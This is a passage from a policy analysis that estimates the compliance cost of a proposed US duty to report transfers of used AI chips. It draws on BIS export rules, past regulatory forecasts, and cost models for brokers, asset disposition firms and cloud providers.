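BIS already has a reporting requirement for some chip sales abroad. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. No licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets certain reporting requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A cloud provider in Malaysia that sells its used servers to an American company's local subsidiary may therefore have to report the sale, while selling them to a Malaysian company would require a licence.

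The rule also requires a seller to get a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing capacity. That is roughly 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. A small cloud provider with 500 H100s would be below it, although Morrison Foerster warns that BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, whoever then holds the chips may need a licence, even if they bought them second-hand.

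Checking customers will probably cost firms far more than filling in forms. Chip exporters and data centres must look into who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Much of this is new for cloud providers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley advises data centre operators, exporters and chipmakers to review and update their compliance procedures, a fixed cost that a firm has to pay even if it never files a report.

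BIS's standard estimate of 29.7 minutes for a licence application is of little use for estimating these costs. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the text of the rule runs to 132 pages. A firm without a compliance department may need to pay a lawyer to find out which parts apply to it. BIS did not ask for comments before issuing the rule, so companies had no formal chance to submit cost figures. They can now comment until 19 January 2027, and their comments may contain some of the first cost figures from firms that handle AI chips.

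### How two earlier forecasts turned out

Two US reporting duties outside export control show how inaccurate such estimates can be. Under the first, created by the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, who owns them. When FinCEN proposed its rule in December 2021, it estimated that a first report would take 70 minutes and cost about $45.

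FinCEN raised its estimate after hearing from businesses. In the final rule of September 2022, it estimated that a company with a simple structure would need 90 minutes, which came to $85.14 at $56.76 an hour. A company with complicated ownership would need nearly 11 hours of its own time and about $2,000 of professional help, for a total of $2,615. FinCEN expected 32.6 million companies to file in the first year, and estimated that their initial reports would cost $21.7 billion. That is an average of about $670 per company, almost 15 times the figure in the proposal. Most of the increase came from including the cost of lawyers and accountants, which the first estimate had left out.

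The total turned out to be too high, because most companies didn't file on time. By early December 2024, about a month before the deadline for existing companies, FinCEN had received roughly 10 million reports, a filing rate of about 30 percent. Some owners were probably waiting for the deadline, and others had never heard of the duty. A federal court in Texas then blocked the rule, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. There seems to be no official measurement of what filers paid, so the $85 estimate was never properly tested.

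The second case has better evidence on cost. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, told listed companies to investigate whether any tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups profited from mining. In its 2010 proposal, the SEC had estimated the cost at about $71 million. A manufacturers' association replied that it would be $9 billion to $16 billion. In the final rule, the SEC estimated $3 billion to $4 billion at the start, followed by $207 million to $609 million a year.

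Companies filed their first reports in 2014. Tulane University and Assent Compliance surveyed some of them and estimated that all the filers together had spent about $709 million and six million staff hours. Assent sells compliance software, so it had a commercial interest in a high number, but the SEC's forecast in the final rule was still four to six times the survey estimate. The SEC's earlier forecast, in the proposed rule, was a tenth of that estimate.

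Most of the second error seems to come from the number of companies. The SEC expected the rule to affect about 6,000, but only about 1,300 filed. The survey's total is roughly $545,000 per filer, which falls within the $500,000 to $670,000 per company implied by the SEC's forecast. The comparison is inexact because the industry models that the SEC adapted also counted work by suppliers, which the survey left out. A 2014 court ruling also led the SEC to drop an audit requirement for most filers, which made compliance cheaper than planned.

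Both agencies' first estimates were too low because they missed work outside the form. FinCEN left out professional advice, and the SEC underestimated how hard it is to get answers from a long chain of suppliers. BIS's estimates of burden hours have the same weakness. The cost of the reference duty should be easier to estimate than that of the conflict minerals rule, because a seller can read the serial numbers off its own equipment and only has to name the buyer, not trace its owners. If BIS also required sellers to establish who controls each buyer, as it now does for some sales abroad, the conflict minerals rule would be a better guide.

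### What one report might cost

The table converts the official times into dollars at FinCEN's rate of $56.76 an hour. The rate dates from 2022, so the same work would cost somewhat more in 2026.

| Filing | Estimated time | Cost per filing |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic export declaration | 3 minutes | $3 |
| Post-shipment report on a high-performance computer | 15 minutes | $14 |
| Export licence application | 29.7 minutes | $28 |
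| Reporting or record-keeping for a licence exception | 1.4 hours | $77 |
| Ownership report, simple company | 1.5 hours | $85 |
| Ownership report, complex company | 10.8 hours and outside help | $2,615 |

The most reasonable estimate for one transfer report is probably $14 to $85, with the low end for a firm that reports often and has its serial numbers in a database, and the high end for one that has to read the instructions first. The cost of an export declaration is too low an estimate for a domestic dealer, who has no shipping paperwork to copy from. Costs could approach the $2,615 figure if a seller needed a lawyer to tell it whether the controls cover its chips, though that would mostly be a one-off expense.

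These figures also allow a rough check on CBO's conclusion. If 420,000 used chips change hands in a year and each is sold separately, the most expensive case, sellers would spend about $36 million at $85 a report. That is a sixth of the $214 million threshold. Confirmations by buyers might double the cost. The cost of staff time for reporting used-chip sales would therefore probably stay below the threshold even under the reference duty.

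Fixed costs are harder to rule out because none of these sources estimates what a broker or an asset disposition firm would pay for software, training and legal advice before its first report. CBO comes closest to covering resellers directly but doesn't estimate how many there are or what each would spend.

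## What does it cost to prepare one report?

Under the reference duty, reporting the sale of 64 used AI chips would take the seller about five hours and cost about $416, or $6.50 a chip. That is 0.03 percent of the price if each chip sells for $25,000. Fixed costs could add hundreds of dollars a chip for a firm that sells few of them. A delay could also add hundreds of dollars a chip if the rules made sales wait for government approval.

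The estimates below combine BIS's figures for similar filings with assumptions, which are marked as such.

### The work, step by step

The seller first has to decide whether the controls cover its chips. The answer is the same for every unit of a model, so a dealer that handles only A100s and H100s needs to look it up just once. Mixed lots take longer, because a pallet of retired servers may hold both controlled chips and exempt graphics cards. Software can check model numbers against a list, but someone has to update the list when BIS changes its thresholds. Exporters already do this, but a purely domestic dealer may not.

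The next step, collecting and checking the serial numbers, is the only one whose length depends mainly on the number of chips. If a server is running, one command can list the serial numbers of all its chips within seconds. If it is off, someone has to either start it or open it to find the labels. The seller then compares the numbers with its purchase records and the buyer's order. Resolving mismatches probably takes the most time. A mismatch can arise, for example, when the manufacturer replaced a faulty chip under warranty and nobody updated the records.

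A dealer that tests its chips before selling them has to start the servers anyway, and may record the serial numbers for the warranty. Reading the numbers electronically also helps catch false labels. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes a US case in which prosecutors say smugglers put a made-up brand on AI chips and shipped them as "adapters".

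The third step is to identify the buyer. The reference duty requires only the buyer's name and the delivery site, which are on the invoice. Customer checks take much longer, but a careful seller already does them to avoid liability under the export rules. Morrison Foerster advises sellers to ask whether the buyer has a real business history, whether its site has enough power and cooling for the chips, and whether the payment comes from the buyer. In one case, alleged smugglers bought chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry.

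Software can compare a name with the government's lists of restricted parties almost instantly, but a person still has to look into possible matches. Software can also help find hidden owners. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends platforms that search corporate filings for links between a buyer and restricted companies. Avellar says these platforms work well as a check before the sale but can't monitor the chips afterwards.

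The seller then fills in and files the report. The best official comparison is in BIS's 2025 document *License Exceptions and Other Authorizations*, which gives time estimates for about 20 kinds of filing. BIS expected 76 notices a year under two licence exceptions, one of which covers certain advanced chips, and estimated that each notice would take one hour. Its estimates for other filings vary widely and include 5 minutes for a report under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, and 20 hours for a semi-annual report on encryption exports. BIS invited public comments on the estimates in September 2025 and received none, so one hour is a reasonable but untested starting point.

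The time needed to complete the form would also depend on how BIS designed it. If the website accepted a spreadsheet, a seller could upload 64 serial numbers as easily as one. If staff had to type each number into a separate box, they would take longer and make more mistakes.

To confirm a delivery, the buyer has to check it against the report, and the seller may have to send reminders. BIS estimates that one type of letter of assurance takes about 31 minutes, and it already requires end-user certificates for some exports. A website could send the reminders automatically, but the confirmation would still have to wait until the buyer opened the crates.

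Some reports will contain errors. A good form would reject a duplicate or badly formatted serial number, but it would accept a valid number from the wrong server. Correcting a typing error should take a few minutes. A seller that discovers it missed a report may decide to disclose the violation to BIS. In *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a Federal Register notice, BIS estimates that reporting a violation takes 2 hours and 50 minutes. Legal fees could exceed the cost of the staff time.

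Finally, both sides have to keep the records for five years. BIS allows 6 minutes for record-keeping under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Most firms keep their invoices anyway, and storing one more file costs almost nothing.

The table shows one way to divide two hours of work per report. It leaves out the time spent reading serial numbers, which is assumed to be another three minutes per chip.

| Step | Minutes per report | Basis |
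|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the controls cover the chips | 10 | Assumption |
| Identify the buyer | 20 | Assumption |
| Fill in and file the report | 60 | BIS's estimate for advanced-chip notices |
| Obtain the buyer's confirmation | 15 | Assumption |
| Correct errors | 9 | BIS's 2 hours 50 minutes, assuming 1 report in 20 needs it |
| Store records | 6 | BIS's estimate for Wassenaar records |
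| Total | 120 | |

### The cost model

A firm's yearly cost has three parts:

yearly cost = fixed cost + hourly wage × (reports × hours per report + chips × hours per chip) + cost of delay

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Yearly spending on software, training and legal advice, however many chips the firm sells | $0, then $20,000 (assumption) |
| Hourly wage | What an hour of staff time costs the firm, including benefits and overheads | $80 (assumption) |
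| Reports | Number of reports the firm files in a year | 1 |
| Hours per report | Work that doesn't depend on the number of chips | 2 (partly from BIS) |
| Chips | Total number of chips on those reports | 64 |
| Hours per chip | Time to read and match one serial number | 0.05, or 3 minutes (assumption) |
| Cost of delay | Value lost while sales wait for approval | $0 |

Suppose a firm sells 64 chips, or eight servers, to one buyer at $25,000 a chip. It spends 2 hours on the report and 3.2 hours on the serial numbers. At $80 an hour, those 5.2 hours cost $416, or $6.50 a chip, on a sale worth $1.6 million.

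The price is also an assumption. CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking cloud spending, puts used H100s at $25,000 to $35,000 in the last quarter of 2026, but other quotes are lower. The $416 would stay the same at a different price, though its share of the sale would change.

The estimated cost of the paperwork is lower with official wage figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compliance Officers* gives a median wage of $38.81 an hour in May 2025, and BIS uses $38 in its estimates. At $38.81, the report would cost $202, or $3.15 a chip. But that wage excludes what the firm pays for benefits, office space and supervision. At FinCEN's 2022 rate of $56.76, the report would cost $295, or $4.61 a chip. The $80 rate is therefore probably high for a compliance officer, though it would be too low for a lawyer, whose median pay alone is about $77 an hour.

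A careful seller would do much of this work even without the reporting duty. If it already knows that the controls cover its chips, has checked the buyer and has the serial numbers on file, the duty adds only the form, the confirmation and any corrections. Those take 84 minutes and cost $112, or $1.75 a chip. A seller that had done none of the work would pay the full $6.50 a chip. If the duty also prompted that seller to spend four hours on customer checks it had been skipping, the cost would rise to $11.50 a chip.

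The example leaves out the buyer's costs. A buyer that spends 31 minutes on the confirmation and three minutes on each chip would incur about $297 in costs, or $4.65 a chip. The two sides together would then spend about $11 a chip. Many buyers inspect servers on arrival, so they already do part of this work.

### How fixed costs change the result

If a seller has a fixed cost of $20,000 a year and makes no other sales, the total in the example rises from $416 to $20,416, which is $319 a chip, or 1.3 percent of the price. The $20,000 could pay for 100 hours of staff time at $80 an hour, plus $12,000 of legal advice and software.

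There is little evidence for the $20,000. No vendor appears to publish a price for chip-reporting software, since firms don't yet have to report chip transfers. BIS says its licence-exception filings need no special equipment or software, which would make that part of the fixed cost zero. Zero is believable for a firm that files one report a year from a spreadsheet, but less so for one that has to connect its warehouse system to a government website.

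An estimate in the same BIS document gives a rough idea of what the initial legal and technical work might cost. A firm must file a one-time report before it can use an exemption for foreign technology that contains a small amount of US technology. BIS estimates that this report takes 25 hours, or $2,000 at $80 an hour. If a seller's fixed cost were also $2,000, the cost in the 64-chip example would be about $38 a chip, or 0.15 percent of the price.

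A firm that sells 64 chips once would probably choose the cheaper approach. Much of the $20,000 would also go to set-up, so the second year should cost less unless the firm pays for a software subscription or the rules change. $319 is therefore closer to a high estimate for a small seller than to a typical one.

Larger sales spread the fixed cost over more chips. The smallest Compute Exchange requests reported by SiliconANGLE were for hundreds of chips, so 64 is a small lot. If the firm sold 500 chips on one report, its cost would fall to about $44 a chip, even with the full $20,000 included.

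### What it would cost if sales had to wait

The reference duty doesn't delay sales, because the seller has 30 days to report after the sale. The cost would be very different if the seller had to wait for BIS to clear each one. BIS already requires some notices for advanced chips before shipment, so a transfer rule could work this way too. If used prices are falling, the loss on each chip is:

cost of delay per chip = price × monthly fall in price × months of waiting

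Assuming a $25,000 chip loses 2 percent of its value a month, a one-month wait costs $500 a chip, about 77 times as much as the paperwork, or $32,000 for the 64 chips. If the contract fixes the price at signing, the buyer bears the loss, paying $25,000 for a chip worth $24,500. Otherwise, the seller bears it.

No source appears to measure the monthly fall in chip prices directly, but several figures allow a rough estimate. Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, a vendor's guide, says older chips tend to lose 10 to 20 percent of their value when a new generation arrives, which Princeton CITP says happens every 12 to 18 months. Philpot reports that used H100s sold for up to $50,000 in mid-2024, before supply improved and prices dropped sharply. The table converts these and earlier figures into average monthly changes and applies each to a $25,000 chip.

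| Basis | Average monthly change | Effect of a one-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the example | −2% | $500 loss |
| Introl's fall per generation | −0.6% to −1.8% | $150–460 loss |
| A100 since its launch in 2020 (Silicon Data) | −1.8% | $450 loss |
| H100 over four years (Silicon Data) | At most −1.4% | At most $360 loss |
| H100 from the 2024 peak to early 2026 (Philpot) | −4% to −5% | $1,000–1,250 loss |
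| All used chips, July 2024 to March 2026 (Barkr) | +0.8% | $210 gain |

The last two rows cover almost the same period but show opposite trends. Philpot's figure starts from the highest price anyone paid for one model, so it overstates the usual fall. Barkr's index covers several models, so it is the better guide to the whole market. A fall of 2 percent a month is reasonable for a weak market, but not for 2026.

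The loss disappears when used prices hold steady and becomes a gain when they rise. Used prices held steady or rose for much of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. In September, 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026) reported that used A100s and H100s were worth far more than if they had lost value evenly over three or five years. H100 rents rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

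Asset disposition firms still advise owners to sell quickly. HOBI warns of a "90-day value cliff" for idle hardware, though it gives no depreciation rate for AI chips. The warning could be right if there is a glut.

A delay can cost the seller interest even when prices don't fall. If the seller has borrowed $25,000 against a chip at 12.5 percent a year, the top rate on the xAI loan, one month's interest is about $260. Under the reference duty, a seller could also incur interest if a marketplace held the payment until the buyer confirmed the report, although a week's delay would cost only about $60.

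Unused chips also earn no rent. In October, the average H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At that rate, a chip in constant use brings in about $66 a day, or nearly $2,000 a month, before electricity and other running costs. The owner could avoid this loss by keeping the chips in service until BIS cleared the sale, unless they were already in a warehouse.

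The buyer might not be able to rent replacements while it waited. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s to rent in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Adding lost rent to the fall in resale value could count some of the same loss twice, because the price of a used chip already depends on the rent its buyer expects to earn.

### Which inputs matter most

A wait for clearance would change the cost per chip most. In the example, a one-month wait at 2 percent would raise it from $319 to $819. Without a wait, the cost per chip depends almost entirely on the fixed cost and the number of chips it is spread over. The table starts from $319 and changes one input at a time.

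| Input | Starting value | Cost per chip if halved | Cost per chip if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $20,000 | $163 | $632 |
| Chips sold, on one report | 64 | $634 | $162 |
| Hourly wage | $80 | $316 | $326 |
| Minutes per chip | 3 | $317 | $323 |
| Hours per report | 2 | $318 | $322 |

To estimate its total cost, a small seller therefore mainly has to know whether it needs a lawyer and new software or can manage with a spreadsheet. Better estimates of wages or filing times would help little.

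The time per chip matters more in very large sales. At three minutes each, reading the serial numbers of the 9,600 A100s that Core 4 offered on eBay would take 480 hours and cost $38,400. One person would need 12 weeks, but the report would be due in 30 days, so a seller of that size would have to read the numbers automatically or assign about three people.

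## What would brokers and asset disposition firms pay?

A broker that sells 1,000 chips a year in 40 sales would spend about $30,400 a year on the reference duty, or $30 a chip. An asset disposition firm that sells 5,000 chips in 50 lots would spend about $48,000, or $10 a chip. At a tenth of those volumes, the cost would rise to about $210 a chip for the broker and $46 for the disposition firm, mostly because the fixed cost would be spread over fewer chips. The volumes and most of the other inputs are assumptions.

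Brokers may worry less about the paperwork than about telling a government who their suppliers and customers are. Disposition firms' costs depend largely on whether their records list each chip or only the server it sits in.

### Brokers that own chips and brokers that match parties

Some brokers buy chips and resell them, earning the difference between the two prices and bearing the loss if the price falls before they sell. Others only match buyers with sellers for a fee, and would have nothing to file because they never own the chips.

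SERI, a non-profit, runs R2, a certification standard for firms that reuse and recycle electronics. Its *Broker Transaction Sheet Guidance* (2024) describes brokered shipments as going from the supplier to the next firm without entering the broker's building. SERI's auditors look for at least three records of each deal, one each from the supplier, the carrier and the firm that receives the goods. These records give both parties' names and addresses and the shipping date, which make up most of a transfer report. Serial numbers may be missing, because auditors can expect to trace them only if the contract required it.

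Many chip brokers probably don't have to meet even this standard. SERI won't certify a firm that only brokers working equipment, because its rules for brokers mainly concern equipment that still needs wiping, repair or recycling. A broker that deals only in tested H100s may therefore have few records beyond invoices and emails, and its first reports could take longer than assumed in the model.

A broker that only matches parties might still do some of the reporting work, because the seller would need the buyer's name and delivery site, which the broker often has. A marketplace such as Compute Exchange could prepare reports for its sellers and charge for it.

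Brokers that own chips could avoid reporting by switching to matching suppliers with customers. On a 64-chip sale, that would save the broker the $416 cost of the report. But the supplier and the customer would then sign a contract with each other, and they could leave the broker out of their next sale.

### Several brokers, several reports

The cost grows with each broker that takes ownership, because every resale needs its own report and confirmation. The table totals the staff time of both sides, excluding fixed costs, and uses the same times per report, confirmation and chip as the 64-chip example.

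| Sales in the chain | One eight-chip server | A lot of 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $265, or $33 a chip | $713, or $11 a chip |
| 2 | $531, or $66 a chip | $1,427, or $22 a chip |
| 3 | $796, or $100 a chip | $2,140, or $33 a chip |

Later sellers could save time by copying the list of serial numbers from the previous sale. But a wrong number in the first list would then appear in every later report, and the mistake might not be noticed until someone started the server.

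BIS could also receive reports of quick resales out of order. Each seller has 30 days to report, and a broker may resell chips within days, so the third report in a chain could arrive before the first. BIS's records would then show a firm selling chips it had apparently never bought. The cost model omits the cost of answering questions about such cases.

At least the reference duty would only require each seller to know its own buyer. Under R2, a certified firm may have to track some equipment through several later firms. It can stop at the first one that also has R2 certification, but only if it registers that part of the chain with SERI.

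### Why brokers guard their suppliers' and customers' names

A broker makes money by knowing who has chips to sell and who wants to buy them. Standard Mobile Company says that during the 2022–2023 shortage, brokers charged two to three times the list price to get buyers a share of the supply. On a $10,000 chip, that is a mark-up of $10,000 to $20,000, which a buyer might have avoided by finding the broker's source.

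The reference duty would give these names to BIS but not necessarily to other traders. Suppose a university sells a server to a broker, which sells it to a cloud company. Each report names only the buyer and seller in that sale, so neither the university nor the cloud company learns the other's name unless BIS's website shows a chip's earlier owners to its new owner.

The delivery site is harder to hide. If the server goes straight from the university to the cloud company, the university has to report the cloud company's address, which it may already know from the shipping papers. A broker that wanted to keep the address secret could have the server delivered to a warehouse first, but would pay for the extra transport.

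The reference duty doesn't require prices to be reported, so it wouldn't directly reveal a broker's profit. Grunewald and Fist's draft rule does require the purchase order, if there is one, which would usually show the price. BIS could then compare two sales of the same chips and work out the broker's mark-up. US freight brokers, who match shippers with trucking companies, already face stricter rules. Those rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require them to record their fee for each deal, keep the record for three years, and let each party to the deal see it.

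A leak could cost a broker more than the paperwork does. If the broker earns 5 percent on a $1.6 million sale of 64 chips, its gross profit is $80,000, over two and a half times the $30,400 compliance budget. The broker could lose such a sale if a leak let the supplier and customer find each other. If the chance of that were 1 in 100 each year, the expected cost would be only $800 a year. Both the 5 percent margin and the 1 in 100 chance are assumptions, and there seems to be no data on either.

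Existing industry rules suggest that firms care more about keeping buyers' names private than recyclers' names. Basel Action Network's *The e-Stewards Standard for Ethical and Responsible Reuse, Recycling, and Disposition* (2022) is the main alternative to R2. It lets a certified firm withhold a buyer's name if the firm can show that the equipment works and sold for at least three times its scrap value. Nearly every working AI chip would qualify. Under SERI's *Downstream Recycling Chain Registration* (2021), firms that choose to register are asked for the name and location of each later vendor in the part of the chain they manage. Those vendors mostly process equipment for the firm, so naming them reveals less than naming customers would.

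Confidentiality rules could remove much of the risk that competitors learn the names. The Export Control Reform Act already protects licence applications from freedom-of-information requests unless releasing them is in the national interest. A report on a domestic sale isn't a licence application, so a new law might have to extend the protection. BIS could also limit which staff see the names and hide a chip's earlier owners from later ones. These measures wouldn't help if someone hacked the database, or reassure customers who don't want a government to know what they buy.

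The government could also leave the names with the manufacturer until it needs them. Under a rule reproduced on FindLaw, manufacturers of certain medical devices must be able to tell the Food and Drug Administration within three working days which distributor has a device. The same arrangement for AI chips would probably give Nvidia a list of the brokers' customers. Brokers might like that even less, because used chips compete with the new ones Nvidia sells.

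### What disposition firms already record

Asset disposition firms tend to keep better records than brokers, partly because their customers worry about data left on old drives. SERI's *Summary of R2v3 Requirements* (2021) says that certified firms must record what equipment they receive, how they process it, and what leaves. Resource Recycling reported a complaint in 2020 that, before this version of the standard, operators often couldn't say when a box of equipment in their warehouse had arrived.

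Chain-of-custody papers show who had the equipment at each stage. SERI's *Audit Guidance to Inbound and Outbound Transaction Sheets* tells auditors to compare documents for the same transaction, such as an invoice and a packing list, and to check that the parties, types of equipment and quantities match. Auditors also look for buyers whose names suggest an unrelated business, such as tyre sales. As with brokered deals, they may be able to trace serial numbers if the contract required the firm to record them.

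Many firms already record serial numbers. The R2 Consultant, an industry blog, recommends recording the make, model, serial number and asset tag of each device on arrival. But a server with eight AI chips may be recorded under a single serial number.

The e-Stewards standard is clearer about this. A certified firm must keep an identification number for each whole device it sells for reuse, and for each component it sells separately, if the manufacturer gave it a number. The firm would therefore record one number for an eight-chip server sold whole, but eight if it sold the chips separately. Basel Action Network exempts some low-value parts, including circuit boards that hold no data. An AI chip is usually mounted on such a board, but it is worth several thousand dollars, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

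Data-wiping certificates are detailed but mostly list parts other than AI chips. Many follow *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its July 2025 draft describes three ways to treat a storage medium. "Clear" puts the data out of reach of someone using the device normally. "Purge" makes the data unrecoverable even in a laboratory but may leave the medium usable. "Destroy" also makes the medium unusable, for example by shredding it.

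Blancco, which sells wiping software, says a certificate under the final guideline should include the manufacturer, model, serial number and method. BitRaser's *What is a Certificate of Destruction?* adds the source and type of the medium. These fields would be enough to identify an AI chip, but the guideline is about things that store data. A sample certificate from Oracle has one number for the whole server and a table of serial numbers for the components the software erased. An AI chip would probably not be in that table, because its main memory loses its data without power.

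| Existing record | What it identifies | Does it list each AI chip? |
|---|---|---|
| R2 custody papers | The parties, and types and quantities of equipment | Only if the contract or the firm's own system requires it |
| e-Stewards reuse record | Each whole device, and each component sold separately | Only if the firm sells the chip outside its server |
| Data-wiping certificate | Each storage medium | Probably not |
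| Destruction certificate | Each item the firm agreed to destroy and document | Only if the customer asks for it |

Under the standards, disposition firms mostly record whole servers and storage drives, so a firm that sells whole servers would have to add the chips' serial numbers. Whole servers are part of the trade. In October, the Japanese company Xtreme-D launched a private AI service on used servers from asset disposition, according to クラウド Watch's *エクストリーム-D、IT資産処分を通じて確保したGPUサーバーを使ったAIインフラ事業を開始* (2026).

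A firm that tests its servers can collect the chips' serial numbers at the same time, but it may need to change its inventory software to store eight chip records for one server.

### Mixed lots, harvested parts and destroyed chips

Only the controlled chips in a mixed lot go on the report. The eBay lot of 9,600 A100s also included 4,200 ordinary processors, according to Tom's Hardware, and the seller could leave those out. Reporting is more awkward when a disposition firm combines its own chips with chips it is selling on commission, because the lot then has two owners and each would have to report its part of the sale.

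Chips without a readable serial number would take longer to process. A dead chip can't respond to a command, and its label may be damaged or hidden under the cooling parts. If 2 percent of the 5,000 chips had this problem and each took 30 minutes to resolve, the firm would spend another $4,000 a year. The e-Stewards standard requires an identification number only if the item has one. A transfer rule would need a similar provision, because otherwise the owner of a chip without a readable number couldn't report selling it.

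A firm may harvest a working chip from a broken server to repair another. The chip's owner doesn't change, so no report is due, but a list of which chips are in which server, made when the servers arrived, is now wrong for both servers. A photograph in Martins's *Can tech ever be truly circular?* (2026) shows loose server chips on a pallet, with a red cone on top to mark their stage in the process. Staff can tell from the cone what to do next with the whole pallet, but for a transfer report they would also have to know which chips were on it.

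The firm also has to report the chips it destroys, and someone has to read each serial number before shredding the chip. The e-Stewards standard requires identification numbers for equipment meant for reuse, so the firm may not have one on file for a chip it scraps. If 100 chips a year fail testing and the firm reports them in monthly batches, the work would take 29 hours and cost about $2,300. Reporting each chip separately would take 205 hours and cost $16,400.

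Selling failed chips to a recycler might not save any work overall. The disposition firm would report the sale, and the recycler would confirm it and later report the destruction.

### Two yearly budgets

The budgets below use the cost model's standard assumptions, including the $20,000 fixed cost and the $80 wage. They cover only reports of sales.

| | Broker | Disposition firm |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 50 |
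| Chips | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Time on reports | 80 hours | 100 hours |
| Time on serial numbers | 50 hours | 250 hours |
| Staff cost | $10,400 | $28,000 |
| Fixed cost | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $30,400 | $48,000 |
| Cost per chip | $30 | $10 |
| Total at a tenth of the volume | $21,040 | $22,800 |
| Cost per chip at a tenth of the volume | $210 | $46 |

The fixed cost is about two-thirds of the broker's budget. A broker with a tenth of the volume would need only 13 hours of staff time a year, and fixed cost would be 95 percent of its budget. If it could manage with $2,000 of fixed cost instead of $20,000, it would pay about $30 a chip, the same as the larger broker.

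The broker would also have to confirm its purchases. If it bought the 1,000 chips in 40 deals, the confirmations would add about $1,650, and checking the serial numbers a second time would add up to $4,000. Its total could reach $36,000, or $36 a chip. A disposition firm that sells only on commission has no purchases to confirm, though its customers would probably expect it to prepare their sale reports.

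Reading serial numbers costs the disposition firm as much as all its fixed costs combined. If the firm already had a list of every chip, its budget would fall from $48,000 to $28,000, or less than $6 a chip. If it had to open servers to find the labels, taking 10 minutes a chip instead of three, the budget would rise to about $95,000, or $19 a chip.

Selling in small lots would also add a lot of work. If the disposition firm sold the same 5,000 chips as 625 separate eight-chip servers, it would have to file 625 reports. At two hours each, they would cost $140,000, or $28 a chip. Two hours is probably too long, since staff who filed that many reports would get faster, but the cost would still be well above that of 50 large lots.

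### How the cost compares with profit

Nobody appears to publish profit margins for firms that broker or dispose of used AI chips. The closest figures cover what owners recover and what the chips resell for. Sugue (2026), in *Iron Mountain says retired IT assets can fund AI projects*, reported that owners can recover 10 to 30 percent of the original price of their hardware. For an 80 GB A100 that cost $10,000 to $15,000, that would be $1,000 to $4,500. That range overlaps too much with Standard Mobile Company's resale range of $2,800 to $4,500 to show the dealer's margin.

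The 10 to 15 percent discount on chips from an unknown server model is a more useful comparison. On a $3,500 A100, the discount is $350 to $525, more than either budget's reporting cost per chip, even at a tenth of the volume. A transfer report wouldn't remove this discount by itself, because it doesn't include the server model.

The next table assumes that profit before reporting costs is 5 percent of the sale price, or $175 on a $3,500 A100 and $1,250 on a $25,000 H100. At a 10 percent margin, every share in the table would be half as large.

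| | Cost per chip | Share of profit on an A100 | Share of profit on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, 1,000 chips | $30 | 17% | 2% |
| Broker, 100 chips | $210 | 120% | 17% |
| Disposition firm, 5,000 chips | $10 | 5% | 1% |
| Disposition firm, 500 chips | $46 | 26% | 4% |

Reporting would be a small expense for either firm at full volume if it sold H100s. A small broker that sold only A100s would lose money on every chip unless it raised its prices, paid its suppliers less or kept its fixed cost down. If its fixed cost were $2,000, reporting would take 17 percent of its profit instead of 120 percent.

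Some small brokers may already pay for much of what the fixed cost covers. Standard Mobile Company says dealers who can handle export rules charge significantly higher prices. A broker that has only sold within the United States would be more likely to pay the full $20,000.

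## What would small cloud providers and universities pay?

A small cloud provider that sells 500 chips in one sale and replaces 100 failed ones under warranty would spend about $38,600 complying with the reference duty, more than 40 percent of it on reporting the replacements. A university that sells 32 chips in one lot would spend about $3,500, or $109 a chip, nearly all of it on finding out what the rule requires. The chip volumes and most of the time estimates are assumptions.

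Cloud providers and universities hold chips for years and seldom sell them, so their costs depend less on how long the form takes to fill out than on which events the reporting rule covers and whether anyone on staff already knows the rule. A broker, by contrast, learns the rule once and then uses it every week.

### Which events count as transfers

A purchase is simple for the provider, which only has to confirm the seller's report. Other events are harder to classify.

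A lease doesn't change who owns the chips, so neither the lease nor the return of the chips needs a report. But if the customer can't cancel and can keep the equipment for a token payment at the end, US commercial law generally treats the "lease" as a sale on credit, and a report might be due on the first day.

In a sale and leaseback, a provider raises cash by selling its chips to a finance company and renting them back. The chips stay in their racks, but the owner changes, so a report is due. If the provider buys the chips back when the lease ends, a second report is due. For 500 chips, the two reports would take 54 hours and cost $4,320. The finance company would have to file the second report, but would probably ask the provider to read the serial numbers. Similarly, under CNAS's inspection scheme, an owner without physical access to a chip would have to arrange the inspection with the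 firm that had it.

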